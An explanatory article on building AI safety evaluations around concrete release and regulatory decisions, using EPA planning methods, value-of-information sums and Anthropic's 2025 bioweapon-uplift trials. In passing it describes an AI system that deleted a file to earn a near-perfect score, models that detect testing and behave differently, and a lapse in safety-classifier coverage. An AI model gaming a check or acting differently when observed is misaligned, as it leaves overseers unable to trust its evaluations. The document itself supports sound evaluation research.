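# Designing AI safety experiments around specific regulatory or deployment decisions

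## What it means to design an experiment around a decision

Developers, governments, universities and independent laboratories test large artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. These structured tests, called evaluations, can be multiple-choice questions about virology, simulated computer networks for the model to break into, or controlled trials in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the model's help. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, whether to add extra safeguards, and whether a legal duty applies to its developer.

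Designing an experiment around a decision means starting with a choice that a particular person or body has to make, asking what they would have to learn to choose differently, and building a test to find that out. Before collecting any data, the designers write down a decision rule, which states what action follows from what result. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, worked roughly this way in 2025, when it ran a trial of how much AI help improved people's plans for a biological weapon while it was deciding which safeguards a new model needed. By contrast, researchers often build a test because the question interests them or the data are at hand, publish a score, and leave others to work out what to do about it.

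Exploratory research pursues an open question without a specific decision in mind. Its findings can still matter a great deal. In 2025, for example, researchers noticed that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Nobody could have written a decision rule for that result beforehand, because no decision depended on it.

Many of the experiments inside AI companies are instead meant to improve the next model. A training team changes the data or the reward, measures what happens, keeps the change if the score goes up and starts the next run. The team makes many choices a week this way, but it can easily undo a bad one and only has to convince itself. Whoever approves a release may find a mistake very hard to undo, and often has to justify the approval to outsiders. The two purposes can also conflict, because once a team has trained a model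 to do well on a particular safety test, a good score on that test is poor evidence about anything else.

### Six questions

An experimenter who means to inform a decision should be able to answer six questions, the first five of them before the work starts.

1. *Who decides?* A release committee inside a company, a regulator and a parliament have different powers and trust different kinds of evidence.
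2. *Between which options?* "Is the model safe?" names no options. Releasing the model as it stands, releasing it with filters on certain topics, and holding it back are options.
3. *What result would switch the choice?* The measured value at which the decision changes, if the designers fix it in advance, is the result threshold. Where no possible result would change anything, the experiment may still be interesting, but it informs no decision.
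4. *What does each kind of error cost?* A test can clear a dangerous model or raise the alarm over a harmless one, and the two mistakes rarely cost the same.
5. *When does the decider need the answer?* A careful trial that ends a month after the launch has missed its decision.
6. *What did the decider finally do?* Only hindsight answers this one. A rule that looked firm on paper may give way to a deadline, or to a result that nobody had planned for.

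### From a decision to a threshold

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written by practitioners at Pattern Labs, a firm that designs evaluations, describes a four-step method for getting from the first question to the third. It applies all four steps to one cybersecurity example. A decision maker must decide whether an AI system may go into use, and worries that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure.

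The designers first settle who will use the result and how. In the example, experts will read the output and form a judgement, so the decision maker won't receive an automatic pass or fail. The result only has to cover the coming year and the decision maker's own jurisdiction. These choices remove whole branches of work. If the state has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to test for attacks on them.

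The designers next write a threat model, which describes who might use the system to do what harm and includes some concrete scenarios. Gekker and colleagues narrow theirs to insiders, meaning developers who already work for an infrastructure operator. This choice strongly affects the next step, in which the designers identify the critical capability, the ability that would make the difference between a failed attack and a successful one. It may be a bottleneck for attackers, the hardest part of the job, or whatever would let them work at scale. An insider can already program and knows the plant, so a model's skill at programming or at scouting the target from outside adds little. The insider lacks the ability to move from one machine to the next inside the network while running malicious code.

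The last step sets the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. Here, that level is reached when code spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts against the security products that the state requires its infrastructure to use. A general test of hacking skill would have been easier to find, since public hacking competitions supply plenty of puzzles, but Gekker and colleagues point out that one widely used competition includes puzzles with little connection to security. A model could do well on those without being more dangerous.

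The level chosen in the last step is a capability threshold. Company policies and some laws use the term more formally, for a named level of ability that triggers set duties, but the logic is the same. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to meet three requirements. Testers must be able to measure it with reasonable effort, a model above it must make the harm more likely, and experts who look at the results must be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it. They put most weight on the third requirement, and it is their reason for settling thresholds at the design stage. People will disagree about where the threshold belongs, and that argument does far less damage during design than during the final assessment. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give another reason to set thresholds early. A company that has already seen its results has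 strong incentives to find them acceptable, but if the threshold was set beforehand, the company has to argue openly for moving it.

The decision also affects how the experiment should be scored. Suppose a model carries out nine-tenths of an attack correctly and fails at the end. A pass-or-fail test gives it zero, which is reasonable if the worry is a model acting on its own. If the worry is a human attacker who could finish the job by hand, a zero is misleading, and scoring each sub-task is more useful. The designer also has to choose which risk to measure, and the right choice again depends on the decision. The options are the whole risk from the system, the risk that remains when its safeguards work as intended, and the marginal risk, which is the risk the system adds beyond that of tools people already have.

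Designing an experiment around a decision does not guarantee a sound measurement. Gekker and colleagues describe an AI system that had to reproduce the contents of a file. It deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and earned an almost perfect score. Their advice is based on experience building tests. They do not compare decisions made with and without the method, and they list experimental validation as future work.

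### An older model from environmental regulation

Pollution control offers better evidence that organisations can work this way routinely. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a planning method, the Data Quality Objectives process, for anyone who collects environmental measurements to choose between two courses of action. The method is old by AI standards, since EPA (1994) replaced earlier guidance that included a document from July 1986. The current version is *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process* (2006), which EPA's *Quality Program Directives* web page, last updated in November 2026, still lists among its non-binding guidance.

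The process has seven steps. Planners state the problem, identify the goal of the study, identify the information they need, define the study's boundaries, develop the analytic approach, specify how much error they can accept, and only then plan the collection of data. In one of EPA's running examples, a waste incinerator in the Midwest has begun to burn batteries and electrical appliances. Its ash may now contain too much cadmium for the municipal landfill, and the hazardous-waste landfill costs far more. Before anyone takes a sample, the planners write down the problem, who will decide, the decision rule, and the limits on time and money. The plant manager will send a container of ash to the hazardous-waste landfill if the mean concentration of cadmium that leaches out of it is 1.0 milligrams per litre or more, and to the municipal landfill otherwise. The laboratory has a week to report,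 and the company wants to keep sampling costs below $2,500, which is much less than the difference between the two landfill bills.

EPA has planners first write the decision rule as though they knew the true concentration, to establish what they would do with perfect knowledge. Data will not help a team that cannot agree on that. Because sample results can be wrong, planners then choose a baseline condition, the assumption that stands until the data overturn it, by asking which mistake would be worse. Around the critical value they define a "gray region", a band of true values where the answer is too close to call and a wrong decision does little harm, and they accept high error rates there. The narrower the band, the more samples they need. EPA suggests starting from a 1% limit on both kinds of error and relaxing it only with a written reason, though its guidance for contaminated soil starts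 from 5% for one and 20% for the other. It warns planners against adopting such figures out of habit, without working through the consequences of each error.

The choice of baseline also matters for AI. A test can show that a model is dangerous, show that it is not, or be inconclusive, and inconclusive results are common. After an inconclusive result, a company that presumes the model harmless until shown otherwise will release it, while a company that presumes it dangerous will apply safeguards. A developer that has not stated its presumption has therefore left open what it will do if the result is inconclusive.

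Other parts of the incinerator example carry over less well to AI. The incinerator's planners took both their limit and their laboratory method from federal regulations. No comparable standard defines how much help with a cyberattack is too much or specifies how to measure it. Sampling ash also doesn't change its chemistry, while some AI models detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

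EPA's experience suggests that the method does not suit every study. The 1994 edition named its second step "Identify the Decision" and its fifth "Develop a Decision Rule", according to a summary by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The 2006 edition gave both steps broader names because EPA had widened the process to cover estimation studies, which are not tied to a well-defined decision. One of its examples is research to support a regulation that does not exist yet, where the options may depend on what the study finds. Much AI safety research is in that position. EPA still asks researchers conducting such studies to state in advance how precise an answer they need, which is less demanding than setting a decision rule but more than most exploratory researchers attempt.

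Setting the criteria before collecting data is worthwhile partly because, as EPA explains, it avoids the cost of "unnecessary, duplicative, or overly precise data".

### Choosing a question that somebody can act on

The law had already supplied the decision in the incinerator case, but people who test AI for governments often have to look for one. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a short talk in Washington, Kevin Wei (2025), a fellow at the US think tank RAND, told evaluators to ask whether showing a given capability would move policymakers to act. Policymakers must both care about the capability and be able to do something about it. Testers should therefore connect the result to an existing instrument, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention, or propose a new one. Wei accepts that the best capability to test may therefore not be the one that is most worrying in itself.

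He then ranks methods by realism, noting that more realistic methods take more money, time and expertise. Multiple-choice questions are the least realistic, followed by open-ended questions and then long tasks with many steps. The most realistic are uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources alone. Most of these are randomised trials. The answer to the fifth of the six questions often determines how realistic a method the tester can use, since a legislator with a vote next month cannot wait for a trial that takes half a year.

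If policymakers' existing concerns determine what gets tested, tests will cluster around dangers that already have an agency and a treaty, and a new kind of danger will go unexamined because nobody yet has the power to deal with it. Wei allows for new instruments, but this only partly solves the problem, because somebody has to discover a danger through exploratory research before anyone can propose an instrument against it. Wei also wants results tied to a model of the risk and a fixed threshold, and his reason is hard to fault. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the one before, comparing each with its predecessor will never raise an alarm, however much capability has grown in total.

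After doing all this, a tester still has to record it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and draws from them a common format for reporting results. The format's first category, design, covers a test's goals and context, so it is the natural place to name the decision the test serves. It also includes preregistration, which means publishing or lodging a study's design and analysis before the results are known. Current practice falls far short of this. Across about 100,000 published results, the paper found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings another team would need to repeat the test. Evaluators who omit these settings probably haven't recorded the decision behind the test either.

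### What a test is worth

Decision theory can help identify tests that are not worth running, even if they are accurate. The value of information is the amount by which a result can be expected to improve a decision. According to the EA Forum's *Value of information* entry, this depends on how likely the information is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be. The value is zero if the information cannot change the decision or if the new decision would be no better.

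The concept of the value of information took its modern form around 1960. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (reissued in 2000), aimed to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for ordinary sampling problems, such as how many items to inspect before accepting a shipment. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Raiffa and Schlaifer defined the value as the expected gain in utility from learning the answer before choosing, while Ronald Howard, in 1967, defined it as the most that the decision-maker should pay to learn it. The two measures can differ for someone who is averse to risk, but they are equal for someone who only wants the lowest expected cost.

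An invented example shows how the sums work. A company has a new model that is dangerous with probability 10%. Releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards costs 100, in whatever unit the company uses for harm. Safeguards cost 5 and remove the harm completely. With no further information, the company compares two figures:

- release without safeguards: 0.10 × 100 = 10
- release with safeguards: 5

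The company adds the safeguards. The two options would have the same expected loss if the probability of danger were 5%, because 0.05 × 100 = 5. Above this action threshold, the more cautious option has the lower expected loss, so the company has reason to act even if it thinks the model is probably safe.

Now suppose the company could find out for certain whether the model is dangerous. It would pay for safeguards only in the 10% of cases that need them, for an expected cost of 0.10 × 5 = 0.5. The expected value of perfect information is therefore 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. No real test can be worth more than that, so a test that costs 6 is a waste of money however good it is. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies this measure to research on global catastrophic risks, using asteroid and comet impacts as the illustration.

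Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, and it is run on 1,000 models like this one, 100 of them dangerous. It flags 90 dangerous models and 180 safe ones, and clears the other 730, of which 10 are dangerous. A flagged model has a 90/270, or 33%, chance of being dangerous, which is far above the threshold, so the flagged models get safeguards. A cleared model has a 10/730, or 1.4%, chance, which is below the threshold, so the cleared models are released without them. The loss from safeguards is 270 × 5 = 1,350, and the loss from the ten missed models is 10 × 100 = 1,000. The total is 2,350, or 2.35 per model, compared with 5 per model without the test, so the test reduces the expected loss by 2.65 per model.

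A second test has the same false alarm rate but catches only 60% of dangerous models. It flags 60 dangerous and 180 safe models, and clears 760, of which 40 are dangerous. A cleared model therefore has a 40/760, or 5.3%, chance of being dangerous. That is lower than the 10% the company started with but still above 5%, so the company adds safeguards to the cleared models too. It does the same thing whatever the test shows, so the test is worth nothing. If the company released the cleared models without safeguards, its cost would be 240 × 5 + 40 × 100 = 5,200, or 5.2 per model, which is more than the 5 per model it would pay to skip the test and add safeguards to every model.

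| What the company learns first | What it then does | Expected cost | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Adds safeguards | 5 | – |
| The truth | Adds safeguards only if the model is dangerous | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Result of a test that catches 90% | Adds safeguards only after a positive result | 2.35 | 2.65 |
| Result of a test that catches 60% | Adds safeguards either way | 5 | 0 |

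At this false alarm rate, a test is useful only if it catches more than about 62% of dangerous models. Improving a test that remains below that threshold doesn't make it more useful, which may surprise researchers used to treating any gain in accuracy as progress.

The weaker test, which was worthless above, becomes useful if the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. If it ran no test, the company would release the model without safeguards, at an expected cost of 2. A positive result would raise the chance of danger to 5.8%, just over the action threshold, and change the company's decision. Using the test therefore lowers the expected cost to 1.84, so the test is worth 0.16. The same test can differ in value because its value depends on the decision and on what the decider believed beforehand, so accuracy figures alone cannot show which tests are worth paying for.

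The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* state a basic theorem that if an experiment costs nothing and its outcome might change the decision, it is always better to wait for the result. Experiments are seldom free for companies and governments, because testing takes staff and delays a launch, and these costs must be subtracted from the experiment's value. Calculating that value also requires a list of options at the start. Exploratory research therefore tends to score zero, because its benefit, if any, often comes from revealing an option or a danger that was not on the list.

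### Why capability thresholds carry the decision

The weak point of the example is the 10% probability that the model is dangerous. Nobody knows that number, and the whole calculation depends on it. Some industries set limits on risk itself. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI companies could in principle write similar rules, for instance that a release must not raise the chance of a successful biological attack by more than a stated amount.

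Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, see advantages in defining limits in terms of risk. A limit on risk refers to the harm that people care about, whereas a threshold based on ability may turn out to concern an ability that does no harm. It also uses the same units for cyberattacks as for pathogens, so that a company does not spend heavily on one danger while tolerating a larger one elsewhere. But they think estimates of the risk from AI are still too unreliable to base such a limit on. The technology has countless uses, and the harm depends on things that no test of the model can measure, such as how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. A company whose release depends on its own risk estimate also has a reason to produce a low one.

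A model's capabilities are easier to establish than its risk. They are only a proxy for risk, but a much closer one than the amount of computing used to train the model. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine further. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, trace how particular capabilities could lead to harm, use both to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework, a policy that pairs capabilities with the safeguards they require.

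A capability threshold is in this sense an action threshold that somebody has worked out beforehand and translated into terms a tester can check. The invented example stated probability and cost explicitly, but a capability threshold describes only what a model can do, so a reader of the policy usually cannot tell what values it is based on, or whether anyone estimated them. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a disaster and seldom how likely that was. One result may be thresholds that are too strict, since an ability does little damage if the people who would abuse it cannot get hold of the model. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies still estimate risk and consult the estimates alongside the test results, giving the estimates more weight as the methods improve.

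## Anthropic's bioweapons planning trial and its May 2025 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic was about to launch Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and had to choose safeguards for each. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic had released earlier Claude models under ASL-2, which relied largely on training the model to refuse harmful requests. ASL-3 added classifiers, separate AI models that read each exchange as it happens and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also added tighter security against theft of the model and rewards for outsiders who found ways past the classifiers. Anthropic had to decide whether ASL-2 was enough for Opus 4.

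According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons because a pandemic could do the most damage. Releasing such a model under ASL-2 might contribute to mass deaths. Applying ASL-3 to a harmless model would use some extra computing and block some legitimate biologists, which mattered to a company with competitors. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, in *Time*, quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan: "We really don't want to impact customers."

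The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, made the decision. They worked from a report by the team that tests models for dangerous abilities and a critique of that report by another internal team.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Most of the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models are rule-out tests, on which a poor score shows that a model is below a capability threshold. Rule-in tests are harder to pass, and passing one shows that a model has crossed the threshold. They are also harder to run because they usually need human participants. If a model does too well to be ruled out but not well enough to be ruled in, the tests don't show whether it has crossed the threshold.

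Anthropic's policy indicated how to treat a model in that zone. The version in force at the launch committed Anthropic to testing whether a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far below" the thresholds that ASL-2 remained appropriate. In EPA's terms, the baseline condition was therefore that the model needed ASL-3.

### The trial

In the test closest to the feared scenario, a controlled trial, Anthropic recruited groups of 8 to 10 people through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor and gave them up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet. Other participants could also use Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 without the safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a non-profit's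 comparison of seven developers, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic divided each AI group's average score by the control group's and called the result total uplift. From its threat analysis, it concluded that an uplift of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. It conceded that a written plan is a much weaker proxy for an attack than a real-world attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and practical skill. It still kept a similar threshold, to be conservative.

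The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53 under an updated version of Deloitte's rubric. Every participant, with or without a model, made at least one error that counted as a critical failure.

Opus 4 passed on these numbers, since 2.53 is below 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4.

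### How firm the 2.53 was

If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have produced an uplift of exactly 2.8. The ratio is sensitive to small changes in the control group's low average, which came from about ten people at most.

Anthropic reported averages of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 42% ± 11% for Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for Opus 4, but did not define the margins. They could be standard deviations, which measure how much individual plans differed, or 95% confidence intervals, which measure how uncertain each group's average is.

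If the reported margins are standard deviations and each group had eight people, each with their own plan, the standard error of the control average is 13/√8, or 4.6 points. Its 95% margin is then about 9 points, which is 36% of the control score and 14% of the Opus 4 score. The relative margin of a ratio is roughly the square root of the sum of the squares of the two relative margins, or 0.39 here. On a logarithmic scale, the range runs from 2.53 divided by e^0.39 (about 1.47) to 2.53 multiplied by it, or 1.7 to 3.7. If the reported margins are already confidence intervals, they are 52% and 21% of the scores, and the factor rises from 1.47 to 1.75.

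| Meaning of the "±" | Range for Opus 4 (2.53) | Range for Sonnet 4 (1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, eight people per group | 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

Whether the margins are standard deviations or confidence intervals, the range for Opus 4 includes 2.8, so the trial could not show that the true uplift was acceptable. Anthropic's caution was reasonable given its data, although it explained the decision only by saying that the result was close. The trial alone places Sonnet 4 below 2.8 only if the margins are standard deviations. Even on that more favourable reading, small groups were unlikely to settle such a close case for Opus 4, because Anthropic would have needed nearly 120 people per group to bring the top of the model's range down to 2.8.

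### A danger line that nobody could reach

The upper threshold has a different problem, which Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* soon after the launch. The control group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would have required a score of 125%. If a plan cannot score above 100%, the largest measurable uplift was 4. Reaching 5 would have required a control group that scored 20% or less.

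The alternative threshold was a raw uplift of 0.8. If raw uplift means the AI group's score minus the control group's, this threshold was unreachable, because the highest possible value was 0.75. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may instead have divided that difference by the AI group's score, though they find this less natural. Under that formula, 0.8 is the same threshold as 5 times, because when the control group scores one-fifth as high as the AI group, the difference is four-fifths of the AI group's score. Opus 4's raw uplift would then have been 0.60.

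With this control group, the trial could clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model was dangerous. That was enough for Anthropic, which had already decided to treat an open question as a reason for caution. It also means that Opus 4's distance from the 5 times threshold was not reassuring.

### What the other tests added

The trial was one of several biological tests for ASL-3. The table gives the main ones.

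| Test | Threshold | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 times or less acceptable; 5 times or more significant added risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Two long virology tasks for the model working alone | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
| Three days of questioning by Deloitte's biosecurity staff | None; a written judgement | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | Substantially more risk in parts of the process |
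| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory-research questions | Human level on all four | Near it on three | At or above it on three |

On the virology tasks, Anthropic required further evaluation for scores between 50% and 80%. Opus 4 scored above that range on one task and within it on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored within it on both. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 partly because it stayed below the rule-in threshold, but it did not clear Opus 4, even though that model was on the acceptable side of a threshold in the planning trial. The difference is defensible because Deloitte's staff found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. But Anthropic made the decision by judging the results as a whole, and an outsider who applied the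 published thresholds one by one would not have reached it.

Some of the tests had little influence. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the image questions, so passing them no longer showed that a model needed ASL-3. Anthropic considered the grading of the weapons questions unreliable.

Anthropic also had to show that neither model needed the stricter ASL-4 safeguards, meant for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. One test, on creative biology, had no clear threshold. Anthropic counted a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence of safety, and Opus 4 scored 0.45 against Sonnet 3.7's 0.41. Wei's objection to comparing each model with its predecessor applies here. Anthropic acknowledged a "frog-boiling effect" and did not treat the test as strong evidence against needing ASL-4.

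### Whether the trial could have changed the decision

Anthropic had largely decided on Opus 4's safeguards before the trial results came in. It explained that, after launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were required and to start improving them in use. It is therefore hard to name a trial result that would have led Anthropic to release Opus 4 under ASL-2 that May, so the trial's value of information for that decision was low. Its value was higher for Sonnet 4, which a high score could have moved to ASL-3.

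Having the safeguards ready also let Anthropic release Opus 4 before its testing was conclusive. Testing takes longer as a model approaches a threshold, and at launch Anthropic had still not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed this one. In Perrigo's *Time* article, Kaplan said that "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic called ASL-3 precautionary and provisional, and kept the option of returning to ASL-2. Without working safeguards, it would have had to choose between delaying the release and making one it could not justify under its own policy. When the possible harm is a pandemic and the safeguards require a moderate amount of computing, even a very low probability of danger justifies using them.

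### Epoch AI's criticism

Ho and Berg wrote their critique for the research group Epoch AI after examining what eight AI companies had published about biological risk. They could not tell where Anthropic's uplift thresholds came from. Anthropic also did not say when it set the thresholds, so readers cannot check whether it did so before seeing any scores. It kept the scoring rubric secret as well. Ho and Berg accept that publishing a rubric might help an attacker, but that risk hardly explains why Anthropic left out the range of possible scores. They ask whom such evaluations are for, since the public, a regulator and the company's own managers need different amounts of detail.

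Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors. Ho and Berg found no thresholds for individual biological tests from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The oddity of Anthropic's 5-times threshold became known only because the company had published it.

Ho and Berg's larger doubt is whether any of these tests measure the danger. A model that does badly on them probably adds little risk, but a good score is ambiguous because the tests leave out skill with laboratory equipment and access to a laboratory. Anthropic was helping to pay for a laboratory trial of AI help for novices. Ho and Berg conclude that the evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons was not strong, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 because the evidence did not exclude the possibility either. Their position is consistent, since the decision under the policy depended only on whether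 Anthropic could rule the danger out. A costly measure, such as withdrawing the model, would be much harder to defend on the same evidence.

### The thresholds after May 2025

Anthropic's policy had stopped prescribing particular tests in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons: fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold requires, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. From then on, the company had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. The figures of 2.8 and 5 were therefore aids to judgement, which partly explains why Anthropic felt free to disregard one of them.

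Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, kept the threshold for helping novices in nearly the same words but limited it to chemical and biological weapons. It contains no figure for uplift. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and instead recommended that developers across the industry provide a strong argument. It committed to maintaining or improving its own ASL-3 protections, but said it could not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendation alone. The original policy was firmer and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

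Anthropic still used the 2.8 figure outside the policy. Its first Risk Report, also from February 2026, listed 2.8 times as the "ASL-3 threshold" and did not list 5 times. For the virology tasks, the summary kept the 80% line but dropped the 50% line that had marked the bottom of the middle zone. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model under ASL-2, had scored 76% on one of those tasks, close to the top of the old middle zone.

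Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and reported the Opus 4 result instead. It now required ASL-3 for any model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, and reserved the expensive trials for weaker models whose safety level was in doubt. In value-of-information terms this was sound, because a trial of Opus 4.6 would not have changed its safeguards. However, Opus 4 became the reference point for later models while Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 posed, and the trials did not show how much uplift had risen since.

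By 2026 the difficult judgement was whether a model crossed a higher threshold, for help with novel weapons. Version 3.0, from February, set it at significant help to threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, towards weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19. In May version 3.3 changed this to a model that could functionally replace one of the world's few leading specialists, and lowered the scale of harm to something comparable with COVID-19 or worse. Version 3.4, from July, keeps that wording. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces the passage in which Anthropic called the change a clarification. The change may matter a good deal, because in June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold, but also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".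 That comes close to the kind of help described in version 3.0, although version 3.0 also required greater harm than the new threshold does.

The safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 also had a gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had not run on conversations with the contractors who give feedback on its models. The gap lasted from the launch of ASL-3 until April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low but not negligible" in February, though to no higher than "low".

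## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices, and the forecasts attached to it

Anthropic's planning trial graded only written plans. In June 2025, a month after the launch of Opus 4, a much larger trial began testing what novices could do in a laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 people eight weeks to attempt the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models.

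The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped pay for the trial. Its update *Latest from the FMF* describes the aim as assessing whether advanced AI can help non-experts carry out expert-level biological tasks. The question concerned AI models in general, and no particular release depended on the answer. Active Site made up for this by seeking forecasts, which few experimenters have tried. While the trial was still running, it approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which then asked 77 forecasters what they expected to happen and how different results would change their estimates of the danger.

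### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, and most were undergraduates. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. After a warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid, they worked on three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into a larger molecule (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The fifth task was measuring a quantity of RNA.

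Active Site told participants what to achieve but not how to do it. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and an inventory of materials that included some they did not need. They could try each task as often as they liked. Firewalls blocked the internet group from using AI tools. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to groups.

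Active Site registered the design and the main outcome before participants started work. It registered the full analysis plan later, but before the researchers learned who was in which group. Two coordinators who knew the groups collected the samples, shuffled them and passed them under code names to staff who did not know them. This blinding mattered because Active Site changed some criteria after the trial began, and staff who cannot tell the groups apart can make such changes without favouring either one. On the second day it eased the standard for moving on from the warm-up task, and after the laboratory work had finished it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure.

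Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The P value for the main outcome was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, an AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time by chance.

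Most of the secondary results favoured the AI group. The clearest was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059), but it was among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. That count somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead is counted repeatedly. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also chose to pool all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

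### What nine completions can exclude

With only nine successes in total, one or two people could reverse the main result. If two more members of the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8% and AI would have appeared to help. The ratio of the two groups' completion rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by two and a half.

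The results do not fit what the designers planned for. Active Site chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, which called for about 75 people in each. Four successes out of 77 give a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 13%, and completion rates of 27% and 40% are both far outside it. These models did not make novices competent at building viruses in eight weeks.

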